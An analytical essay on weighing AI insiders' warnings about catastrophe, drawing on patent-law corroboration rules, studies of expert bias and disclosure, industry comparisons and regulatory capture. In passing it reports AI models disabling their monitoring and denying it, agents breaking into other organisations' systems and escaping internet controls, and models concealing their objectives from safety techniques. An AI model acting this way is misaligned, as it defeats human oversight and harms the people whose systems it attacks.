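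*Price v. Symsek*, a 1993 decision by the US appeals court for patents (the Federal Circuit), shows how the requirement works. Richard Price said that he had devised a system for recovering waste heat from furnaces before two engineers at US Steel patented it, and that they had got it from him. He produced a drawing dated March 1982. His company's secretary swore that the firm routinely kept such drawings and that she remembered seeing this one around then. The patent board rejected her evidence because she hadn't shown that she understood the drawing.

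The court thought the board had asked for too much. The secretary only had to support the date, because the board could see for itself what the drawing showed. The judges called for a "rule of reason", under which a court considers all the evidence together and asks whether it makes the inventor's story highly probable. But some corroboration is required, however believable the inventor seems, partly because "honest witnesses can convince themselves" over time that they conceived a valuable invention.

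The court listed eight factors that bear on whether an inventor is credible and adequately corroborated. Suppose an employee tells a Senate committee that, in an internal test in June, an unreleased model switched off the software monitoring it and then denied having done so. The factors carry over fairly well:

| Factor in *Price v. Symsek* | What the committee could ask |
|---|---|
| Delay between the event and the trial | Did the employee report it that week, or only after resigning? |
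| Interest of corroborating witnesses | Do the colleagues who confirm it own the same shares, or want the same law? |
| Contradiction or impeachment | Does anyone who was there dispute it? Has the employee told it differently before? |
| Corroboration | Are there logs, or an incident report that somebody else wrote? |
| Corroborating witnesses' familiarity with the details | Did the colleagues read the logs, or did they hear the story at lunch? |
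| Improbability, given the state of the art | Have released models done anything similar? |
| Impact of the invention on the industry | Did the company repair the monitoring or delay the model? |
| Relationship between witness and alleged prior user | Are the colleagues the employee's friends or subordinates? |

The state of the art is a weaker guide for AI models than for furnaces, because an unreleased model may well do things that no released model has done. The factor about impact is more useful than it looks. If an important invention had existed earlier, people in the industry would probably have noticed and used it. Similarly, if a model disabled its monitoring, someone at the company should have reacted, leaving evidence such as messages, meetings and changed code. If there is no such evidence, either the event didn't happen or the company ignored it, and the committee would want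 to know which.

The supporting evidence also has to be independent. In a 2018 case, Apator v. Kamstrup, an inventor offered emails and drawings to prove the date of his invention. But the emails didn't identify their attachments, so the court had only his word that the drawings were what he had sent. The law firm Finnegan quotes the judges as saying that corroboration "must not depend solely on the inventor himself". A screenshot that only the employee can date or explain has the same weakness. The July attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, is well corroborated, because Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

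Coxon's warnings need corroboration just as Hubinger's do, even though Coxon has left and given up his unvested shares. In Thomson v. Quixote, decided in January 1999, the Federal Circuit held that an inventor with no stake in the lawsuit doesn't need corroboration. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana, the court reasoned that the corroboration rule exists to counterbalance an inventor's self-interest. Within six months, another panel of the same court rejected that reasoning and required corroboration for disinterested witnesses too. The second decision suits AI better, because someone with no money at stake can still misremember a test or come to believe a story after telling it often.

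The comparison with inventors is unfair to insiders in one respect. An inventor can keep a dated notebook, but an employee who takes company logs home may be breaking the law, and the company controls nearly all the corroborating evidence. Missing documents therefore count for less against an AI employee than they would against an inventor. When a party to a lawsuit fails to produce evidence it controls, a court may infer that the evidence would have hurt its case. A committee could draw the same inference about a company that refuses to show its logs, allowing for genuine reasons such as security.

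Corroboration works for observations because the events observed leave traces. It can do little to support an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. A 2024 email in which Hubinger gave the same 10% would show that he held the view then, but not that the view is right.

### What a stake does to honest experts

A stake can influence even experts who are trying to be honest. Daniel Murrie, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, and colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two tools for assessing offenders, in return for scoring some case files at $100 each. When 108 of them came back three weeks later, a lawyer met with them for about 15 minutes and explained that the files concerned sex offenders whom a state might detain after their sentences. He told half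 of the experts that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence.

In fact there was no legal case, and everyone scored the same files. Only four people guessed this. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that on the 40-point Psychopathy Checklist, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The researchers then paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, as a trial would. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher. Ordinary measurement error should produce this in fewer than 3% of pairs. The largest differences between the groups were 0.85 of a standard deviation.

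The experts' experience and specialty didn't explain the differences. When the researchers sent them the results and asked who was most vulnerable to this bias, public employees named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones. An insider's assurance that money doesn't affect her judgement is therefore weak evidence, even if she means it. Not every expert favoured their own side, though, so the experiment doesn't show that any particular expert is biased.

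The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* notes that the drift was much larger on the Psychopathy Checklist, which requires more judgement, than on the other tool. This is the finding that matters most for AI, because almost nothing constrains a researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction, whereas counting how often a model lied in a thousand trials leaves little room for drift.

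Real cases show wider gaps. Prosecution experts averaged about 24 points and defence experts about 18 for the same people, according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training*. Some of that gap may arise because lawyers hire experts who already lean their way, which Murrie ruled out by assigning sides at random. Larger fees and longer contact may also contribute. AI insiders have usually chosen their employers and spent years with them, so 15 minutes with a lawyer could well understate the effect. But an AI company's "side" is harder to identify than a prosecutor's, because a prosecutor plainly wants a high score and an AI company might gain from either alarm or calm.

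Drug companies' interests are clearer, and there is much more evidence about them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review of medical research, covers 75 papers that compared studies by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, although the reviewers rated the evidence for that as low-quality. The reviewers had only four papers on harms and couldn't draw a conclusion from them.

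The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means hiding from participants or researchers who is getting the treatment. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a result, including how it frames the question and which results it publishes. Part of the gap also has an innocent explanation, since a company may pay for trials mainly when it has good reason to expect success. But that doesn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with their own results.

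Companies that test their own AI models can also choose which tests to include in a safety report and how to summarize the results. Even if every test in the report is sound, leaving others out could make the company look better than it should. Readers can protect themselves a little by reading the results before the company's summary.

### Disclosing the interest

The usual remedy is to make experts declare their interests and let listeners adjust. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that this can backfire. In the experiment, 147 students played a game about the value of jars of coins, as either advisers or estimators. Advisers could examine each jar closely. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from a few feet away and then guessed its value. Estimators earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the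 estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed high. The researchers told only some estimators about this conflict.

The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested $16.48, because the students tended to underestimate. Those with a hidden conflict suggested $20.16, and those whose conflict was disclosed suggested $24.16. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the full results, also compares this advice with the advisers' private estimates. Advisers inflated their advice by $3.32 on average when the conflict was hidden and by $7.10 when it was disclosed.

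The researchers suggest two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate to cancel out the discount they expect, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. The estimators seemed to discount the advice more after disclosure, though the difference wasn't statistically significant, and their average error still rose from $5.14 to $6.69. They also earned less and the advisers earned more, but both results narrowly missed significance.

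People aren't usually experts on coin jars, so Cain and his colleagues ran a second experiment, with 261 people and the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The average price was about $190,000. Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000 and those with a disclosed one $255,000. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, but disclosure had a similar effect on earnings to that in the first experiment.

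Other researchers have found that disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), Cain and Banker reply that it works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. They acknowledge the argument that feedback, penalties and professional norms could reduce the harm outside the laboratory. An AI researcher with a public reputation has more to lose by exaggerating than an anonymous student in an experiment does. Still, an executive's admission that they own shares is no reason for a listener to be less cautious.

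It is also hard to discount a number after hearing it. In an unpublished experiment described in Cain's dissertation, Cain and Moore showed 112 students figures that were 50% too high or 50% too low, then asked them to estimate the true values, such as the population of the United States. Some students learned that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. Their answers still shifted toward the figures, and the warnings made no significant difference. Anyone judging extinction risk would do well to write down an estimate before hearing Hubinger's 10%.

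A second adviser with no stake seems to be a better remedy. Robertson (2011) reported in the *Emory Law Journal* that having an unbiased adviser was the strongest influence on how well laypeople decided. He suggested subsidising second opinions, and also blinding, in which an expert doesn't know which side is paying. Governments could pay for second opinions on AI, but blinding can't work for Anthropic's staff because they know who employs them.

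### Where the comparison with courts fails

Victorian reformers could safely let interested witnesses testify because the other side could cross-examine them. Coxon made his claims on X and in interviews. Journalists questioned him, but they couldn't compel him to answer or produce documents. A congressional hearing is closer to a trial because witnesses can be put under oath, but each member typically gets only a few minutes for questions and has rarely prepared as a trial lawyer would.

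Courts also try to give opposing experts the same evidence. In Murrie's experiment everyone read the same files, so the disagreement between the two groups must have come from the side they were on. When a researcher at Anthropic and a professor disagree about an unreleased model, the researcher may be biased or may know more, and a listener can't tell which from the disagreement alone. Her colleagues have the same access, but most of them also have the same employer and the same kind of shares. Independent testers can learn some of what insiders know when companies give them access.

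DNA tests have freed people whom juries convicted on the word of confident forensic experts, and courts have learned from these cases which kinds of testimony to distrust. No one has been able to check a forecast of human extinction against later evidence, so nobody knows how large a discount such forecasts have deserved.

Courts also have a rule for deciding cases when the evidence is inconclusive. Price had the burden of proof, so if he couldn't show that his story was highly probable, the US Steel engineers would keep their patent. The judges in his case quoted Justice Harlan's explanation that a standard of proof should reflect how bad each kind of mistake would be. Criminal courts require more proof than civil courts because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

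A legislator who ignored every uncorroborated warning would be adopting the patent rule without asking whether its trade-offs suit AI. How much corroboration she needs should depend on what she plans to do. If an employee reports that a model disabled its monitoring, his word alone may justify ordering the company to preserve its logs, since that does little harm if he is wrong, but it wouldn't justify banning the company from training new models.

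## Working out which way the speaker's interests push

An AI company might gain from either alarm or calm about AI. So a legislator who learns that Dario Amodei owns a large stake in Anthropic can't tell from that alone whether his estimate of the danger is likely to be too high or too low. She first has to work out whether alarm or calm would benefit him more.

### Drawing up a ledger

She can make a table with two columns, one for what the speaker gains if people believe AI is very dangerous and one for what the speaker gains if people believe it is safe. Each table should cover one speaker at one date, because interests change when shares vest, a company prepares to go public or a lawsuit begins. She should stick to things she can check, such as shareholdings, customers and court filings, and leave out guesses about character. For each entry, she asks how much is at stake, how soon, and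 whether this particular statement could affect it.

Lists of the ways a warning could serve an AI company's interests usually start with advertising. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark in 2023 that "doomsaying is great marketing". He was responding to a one-sentence statement, signed by many AI executives and researchers, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He added that discussing a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than dealing with the errors, bias and surveillance its products already cause, but he thought most of the signatories were sincerely worried.

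Alarm can also attract investors who want a share of something so powerful, and recruits who want to work on the most important problem they can find. It can make a company look more responsible than its rivals. It also justifies the career of a researcher who has spent ten years on alignment.

The second column lists the ways a warning can hurt the speaker. Customers may avoid a product whose maker calls it dangerous, and lawyers can quote the maker's warnings in court. Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. An executive who has publicly given odds of catastrophe has made it easier to prove that the company knew of the risk. Investors may also sell their shares. Business Today's *Machine vs. man* reports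 that many did so in September after Amodei called for slower development and two rivals agreed with him, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX builds the Grok models. Stricter law also belongs in this column, unless it would hurt the speaker's competitors more than the speaker.

The table fills in the ledger for four people as of September 2026. The safety researcher represents a typical one at Anthropic, and the other three are real people.

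| Speaker | Gains if people are alarmed | Gains if people are calm | Which way the interests push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | A product that looks powerful, a company that looks responsible, recruits who care about safety | An easier share sale, fewer lawsuits, looser rules, steady customers | Unclear |
| A safety researcher with Anthropic shares | More money and respect for the field, a career that looks worthwhile | The share price, good relations with the employer | Towards alarm about the problem and calm about the employer |
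| Jacob Coxon, after resigning | Attention, a possible career as a campaigner, vindication for quitting | The value of his OpenAI shares, the chance of another job in the industry | Slightly towards alarm |
| Yann LeCun, critic of the warnings and head of an AI company | Possibly more interest in alternatives to today's language models | Investment in his company, freedom to build, vindication of what he has said for years | Towards calm |

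Amodei's interests push strongly in both directions. He and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each sold shares worth more than $280 million the day after the company's stock-market debut on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. He had published his essay calling for a slowdown about ten weeks before that sale. The essay could have lowered the price he got by threatening the company's growth, or raised it by persuading investors that Anthropic had something extraordinary. An outsider can't tell which. In such cases, the legislator should trust the estimate less but not adjust it up or down.

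A safety researcher's interests can push in different directions for different statements. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, as Dina reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026), so a researcher who embarrassed the company in September might have got less for those shares in November. If Hubinger holds shares, as staff commonly do, he had a financial reason to write that Anthropic was trying its best and not to write that it had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. A reader should therefore believe the second statement more readily than the first, even though both appeared in the same post. His 10% estimate is a different case, because it makes his field look more important and doesn't single out his employer.

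Coxon no longer has an employer to please. But he has publicly left a career over this danger, and it would be painful to conclude later that he was mistaken. LeCun has a similar stake in the opposite view. He has said for years that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and he now runs a company that is building something else, so he would lose money and credibility if they turned out to be as powerful as Hubinger fears.

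### Why so many AI companies play the danger down

The ledger can't settle which way Amodei's interests push, but comparing companies can test the claim that alarm is good marketing. If fear sells AI, the people who make the most money from AI should be spreading fear. In late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely collected technology executives' statements about extinction for *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete. He found that leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all acknowledged the risk, but Musk was the only person running one of the largest technology companies who had explicitly done so.

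The others had mostly dismissed the idea or avoided it. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped. Tim Cook of Apple, asked about it on television, called for regulation and didn't answer the question. But Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the 2023 statement, and Sundar Pichai of Google told an interviewer that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology. Nvidia's market value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years since ChatGPT came out, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had never worried about AI.

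Several of these people have spoken again since the warnings of September 2026.

| Speaker | Before 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | AI is "no different than how microwaves work" | A "0% chance" that the world ends by 2030 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid | Opposes a coordinated slowdown and thinks each company should make its own systems safe |
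| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | "Not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving | Superintelligence isn't worth pursuing unless it helps people and stays under their control |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | Had warned of extinction for about a decade | "Dario is right" |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity in 2015, but didn't expect extinction by 2023 | Development should be slower than it could be |
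| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Acknowledged the danger, then wrote a long essay in October 2024 on how well things could go | An extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk |

Huang went further than anyone else in the table. In an interview that Hong describes in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026), he called the predictions of catastrophe irresponsible and unscientific, and accused the people making them of having ulterior reasons, though he admitted he didn't know what those were. His own motives are easier to identify, because Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train and run their models. Demand for those chips has pushed the company's value to around $5.3 trillion, according to Eastern Eye's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says there is a zero per cent chance*. Huang replies that Nvidia's success depends on customers deploying AI safely. That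 gives him a reason to want safe products, but not to tell the public that they might be dangerous.

Huang's figure needs at least as large a discount as Amodei's, because Huang's interests clearly push towards calm. It doesn't strictly contradict Hubinger's, since Huang was talking about 2030 and Hubinger about the next decade. But zero is an extreme probability for anything that depends on systems nobody has built, and Hong reports no calculation behind it.

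Defenders of the marketing explanation can reply that companies make their money in different ways. Nvidia sells to every developer, so it loses orders if any of them slows down. Meta earns money from advertising and has released models that anyone can download, and a frightened government might forbid such releases. Microsoft sells software to cautious companies. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to their most capable models and need enormous sums to build the next ones, so a reputation for dangerous power may be worth much more to them than to the others.

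This is a good reply, and it means that the silence of Apple and Amazon can't refute the charge against Anthropic. But it also narrows the charge from alarm selling AI in general to alarm selling the products of two or three companies. The timing of their leaders' warnings can test this narrower claim, because leaders who use fear to raise money should sound most alarmed when they most need money.

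Altman's record doesn't fit this well. OpenAI needed far more money in 2023 and 2024 than in 2015, yet Lovely shows him growing calmer over that time. In November 2023 he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and in a September 2024 essay the only downside he specified was disruption to jobs. Amodei also became more optimistic in public as Anthropic grew. Lovely argues that investors, lawyers and the prospect of regulation push the head of a large company to sound reassuring, though he allows that Altman and Amodei may also have changed their minds.

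By September 2026 both men were warning about AI again. Anthropic was about to sell shares, which fits the view that the warnings are marketing, but OpenAI had recently postponed its own listing, as NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI* notes. Another, more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, which Amodei cited in his essay as a sign of what more capable systems could do.

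Marketing probably affects when companies repeat their warnings and how loudly, but it poorly explains why their leaders came to believe them. A determined sceptic could say that Altman used fear when he wanted attention, dropped it when he wanted customers and took it up again when he wanted something from politicians. That may be true, but if the sceptic would have found a selfish motive in anything Altman said, then Altman's statements are not evidence for the sceptic's theory.

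### Tobacco, nuclear power and Exxon

Companies with a dangerous product have usually denied the danger. Kayser-Bril (2026) recalls in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, when scientific findings were threatening their business. They decided to call for more research and to argue that the existing evidence couldn't justify regulation. Other industries copied them. The nuclear industry, whose product really could cause a catastrophe, always played down either the chance or the likely size of an accident.

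Someone who trusts the AI warnings could count this in the warnings' favour. If guilty industries deny harm, a company that volunteers a warning is speaking against its own interest. Kayser-Bril instead thinks AI executives talk about the end of civilisation to shift attention away from discrimination, deepfakes and other present problems, which European politicians were trying to regulate in 2023. He points out that some executives, including Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models that year, but that none of them stopped building.

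The two harms differ too much for the comparison alone to support either conclusion. Smoking was killing customers in 1953, and their families could sue. No one can sue over an extinction that hasn't happened, so an admission would have cost a cigarette company far more than a warning about 2035 costs an AI company. The nuclear comparison is closer because it also concerns a future disaster, and it suggests that talk of catastrophe usually costs a company money, through cancelled projects if not damages.

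A fairer comparison with tobacco would look at how AI companies treat harms that people can blame on them now. Kayser-Bril also cites a March 2026 trial in which experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addicting people, much as a cigarette company would have argued. By contrast, when Anthropic searched its own records and disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers, it admitted to harm that had already happened to identifiable victims. Such an admission deserves more credit for candour than any number of remarks about superintelligence.

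The dates are also a problem for Kayser-Bril's theory. He suggests that executives saw how well the story worked in 2023 and pushed it. That could explain why they repeated it so often, but Musk and Altman were saying much the same in 2015, when there was no European law to distract anyone from.

Exxon is a useful comparison because historians can check what the company said against what it knew. Its scientists had been projecting global warming since the late 1970s. In "Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections" (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes found that between 63% and 83% of those projections accurately predicted later warming. The average projection was about 0.2°C per decade. Meanwhile, the company paid for newspaper advertisements written like editorials. In an earlier study, Supran and Oreskes found that in about 80% of its internal documents the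 company accepted that people were warming the climate, but in 81% of the advertisements it expressed doubt.

People who are suspicious of AI companies often cite Exxon, but that case is mainly a reason to distrust companies' reassurances. Exxon's scientists were right, and the company told the public to worry less. If Coxon is right that AI executives admit fears in private that they play down in the press, AI companies are doing something similar on a smaller scale. Zuckerberg may have done so before anyone was selling chatbots. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to stop talking about the dangers of AI, and brought LeCun along to help. He didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

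If the marketing explanation is right, executives should be calm in private and frightening in public, the reverse of Exxon. Internal messages could show this, and a legislator with subpoena powers could ask for them. The little evidence so far suggests otherwise, though it comes from one anonymous person. An employee at one of the leading companies told Lovely about discussing the subject with basically everyone relevant in very private settings, and said the concern was usually genuine. Even if private and public fear matched perfectly, there would be an important difference from Exxon, whose scientists were modelling a physical system and could check their work against temperature records. No AI company has a projection of human extinction that has been tested in a comparable way.

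### What Coxon gave up

Internal messages are hard to get, so people often judge sincerity by what the speaker gave up. A costly signal is a statement or act that requires a bigger sacrifice than someone who didn't believe its message would make. Talk alone rarely qualifies. A listener can test an act by asking what someone who didn't believe the warning would have done in the same position, and whether the speaker got something else in return.

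Coxon's resignation does fairly well on this test. He told Axios that employees must stay at Anthropic for six months before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep, and he left after four. Two more months would have taken him to early November, shortly before the company listed. Outsiders don't know how many shares he was due, but the listing was the largest share sale on record, and he could soon have sold some of his. Someone who only wanted attention could have kept the shares and posted the same thread in the week of the listing, when people would still have noticed it. Axios contrasts him with researchers who resigned from Google and elsewhere over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested.

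His statement that he no longer has anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" is true, but he kept his equity in OpenAI. If alarm is good advertising for the whole industry, those shares benefit from it. But his thread accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and he has proposed a temporary ban on improving capabilities, which would probably hurt the shares badly. His equity is therefore weak evidence that he was pretending to be afraid, though it is a reason to check his claims about which company is worse.

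Coxon's sacrifice is evidence that he believes what he wrote. It only indirectly supports his claim about what the people building AI believe, because most of them stayed.

### A warning written by lawyers

In October, Anthropic repeated the warning in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders. Companies have to be careful what they say there, and Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the company acknowledged this concern "within our organization". The risks to the business took up more than 90 pages.

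The law punishes a company much more for leaving a risk out of its prospectus than for exaggerating one. A mention of extinction there therefore doesn't show that the company's lawyers thought it had to be included, and it isn't necessarily more credible than a warning made elsewhere. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a company's registration statement misstates an important fact or leaves out a fact it should have included, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover, at most, the amount by which the shares have fallen below the offer price. Someone who paid less for the shares because a warning was exaggerated has no such loss.

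Investors whom the warning scared away can't sue either. The Supreme Court decided a nearly identical case in *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975). An antitrust settlement required a company to offer cheap shares to shops that had used its trading stamps. A shop that turned the offer down later claimed that the company had deliberately written a gloomy prospectus so that it could sell the unwanted shares to the public at a higher price. The Court held that only people who had bought or sold shares could bring such a case.

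Warnings also protect a company. If a buyer later complains that Anthropic was too optimistic about its future, the company's lawyers can point to the pages that listed what might go wrong. By October, they had little choice but to mention extinction, because leaving it out would have looked like concealment. Amodei had publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and Hubinger's post had made news around the world. Six weeks before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) was already making fun of the lawyers who would have to write the paragraph on extinction.

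Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before they go public. Anthropic would therefore probably have included the statement about extinction whether or not its directors worried about it, so the statement is weak evidence of sincerity.

Other parts of the prospectus are more informative. Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. The first claim is about something that has already happened. A company gains little from inventing a defect in its own product, and customers and investors would both read about it. A regulator should ask for the test results behind this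 claim.

### What happened to the share sale

If the warnings had frightened investors away, repeating them would have been expensive. In September, The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* suggested that Hubinger's post might complicate Anthropic's IPO. But Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut* reports that investors asked for more than $500 billion of shares. Anthropic raised the number of shares on offer from 825 million to about 980 million and priced them at $83, above its announced range of $70 to $78. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November.

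The price then fell quickly, closing at $81.91 on 24 November, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). Market analysts blamed a wider fall in technology shares, doubts about how highly investors were valuing AI companies, and the cost of data centres. None of the analysts The Straits Times quotes mentioned extinction. At that price, people who bought at $83 have a loss of about $1.09 a share, which they could in principle sue over, although Anthropic could avoid paying by showing that the price fell for reasons unrelated to its prospectus.

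The warnings didn't prevent the largest share sale on record, so "an easier share sale" deserves less weight in Amodei's ledger than it seemed to in September. But nobody can say what the shares would have fetched if Anthropic's staff had kept quiet. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting staff options and other shares still to be issued, while bankers and journalists had been discussing $2 trillion in early October. The difference could reflect fear of AI, fear of rising interest rates or ordinary bargaining. The sale also doesn't prove that warnings of doom attract investors, who had a simpler reason to buy, since Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, against $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025.

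### Pauses and withheld releases

A company can also act on its warnings. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the same period. In September, after one of OpenAI's agents got past controls on its internet access, OpenAI announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. It then dropped plans to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relied on a Wall Street Journal report, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

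A company's decision to pause work or withhold a model is better evidence than anything an executive writes on X, because it costs the company money. Rivals keep working during a pause, expensive computers may stand idle, and the company earns nothing from a model it doesn't sell.

The pauses are strong evidence that OpenAI considered its controls inadequate for the models it already had, and GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation is good evidence that the test results were bad. Neither is much evidence of whether Altman expects a superintelligence to kill people. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, a Senate investigation had begun, and customers would soon be running the next model on their own systems. Sensible managers would have stopped to fix the problem, as a carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes, even if they thought human extinction was a fantasy.

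The same reasoning applies to companies whose leaders play down the danger. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He opposes a coordinated slowdown, so nobody would take the delay as proof that he secretly fears extinction.

A pause would be stronger evidence if no accident had forced it and if rivals were gaining ground. Anthropic has come closest to this in its dispute with the Pentagon. It refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Nolan notes that Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. This is persuasive evidence that Anthropic's leaders are willing to risk business over a limit they have set.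 But the limit concerns what people do with AI, and a company could hold to it without believing that AI might escape human control.

More relevantly, Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as adding, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Anthropic gave up nothing that day by making the promise, which probably reassured some of the people buying shares.

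Pausing could be extremely expensive for Anthropic. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. A company that expected to stop for long would be unlikely to sign such contracts. But the founders and a trust that can elect most of the directors together control Anthropic, so ordinary shareholders couldn't remove Amodei for pausing, and they wouldn't be a good excuse if he never did. If he does stop a promising training run before anything has gone wrong, outsiders will have much better evidence of what he believes.

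### Statements from before there was money

Some warnings are informative because the speakers had little to gain, even though they gave up nothing by speaking. In February 2015, almost a year before he and others founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI model to advertise, no rival to hinder and no AI shares to sell, and he is unlikely to have invented the fear to promote a product that came out seven years later. Amodei's record goes back further, to 2013.

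Altman did have some self-interested reason to warn about AI. In June 2015, when he was already helping to set up OpenAI, he joked in public that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. A new organisation devoted to safe AI also needed donors who thought that unsafe AI was a serious danger. The February statement is less compromised by self-interest than the June one, and both are less compromised than anything he has said since OpenAI began charging customers.

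Old statements have two weaknesses, though. They show only what someone believed at the time, and Altman has since sounded both calmer and more worried. They also contain no inside knowledge. In 2015 nobody had seen a system remotely like GPT-6 Astra, so Altman was relying on arguments that anyone could have read in published books. The best evidence that he was sincere therefore dates from when he knew least about advanced AI.

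Old reassurances need the same scrutiny. In 2016, before Meta had a chatbot, Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, but his company was already investing heavily in AI and worried about lawmakers. His calm may be as sincere as Altman's fear, but its early date doesn't make it much more credible.

### Belief and truth

None of these tests can show that a warning is true. In the autumn of 1844, some American farmers who followed the preacher William Miller left their crops to rot because they expected Christ to return on 22 October. The farmers had no financial interest in the prediction, and their neighbours could hardly doubt their sincerity, but the prediction was wrong.

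Unlike the Millerites, Coxon had worked on the thing he was worried about, and his three years of pretraining research are a reason to listen to him. That reason doesn't depend on what he gave up, since he would have known just as much about AI if he had stayed until November and kept the shares.

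## Testing the charge that warnings are meant to shut out competitors

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for new laws to deal with the dangers they describe. Some critics accuse insiders of stressing catastrophe to get rules that established companies can afford to follow and newcomers can't. Such rules are called a regulatory moat because they protect established companies from competition. The accusation is about why insiders speak and what they want from lawmakers, so someone can make it without denying that AI is dangerous.

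In September 2026 President Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The economist George Stigler had answered that question about 50 years earlier, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express.

### How a company can profit from regulation

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them and that it mainly benefits them. A government can do things for a company that the company can't do for itself, such as keeping competitors out of its market. He cited the American board that licensed airlines, which had not let a new major carrier start since 1938. Passengers paid for this, but each lost too little to spend time on airline policy, while each airline gained enough to hire lobbyists.

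Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983) how a company can gain even from a measure that raises its own costs. If the measure raises its rivals' costs more, they have to charge more or sell less, so the company can raise its prices or take some of their customers. Its profits grow if the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost, even if no rival goes bankrupt.

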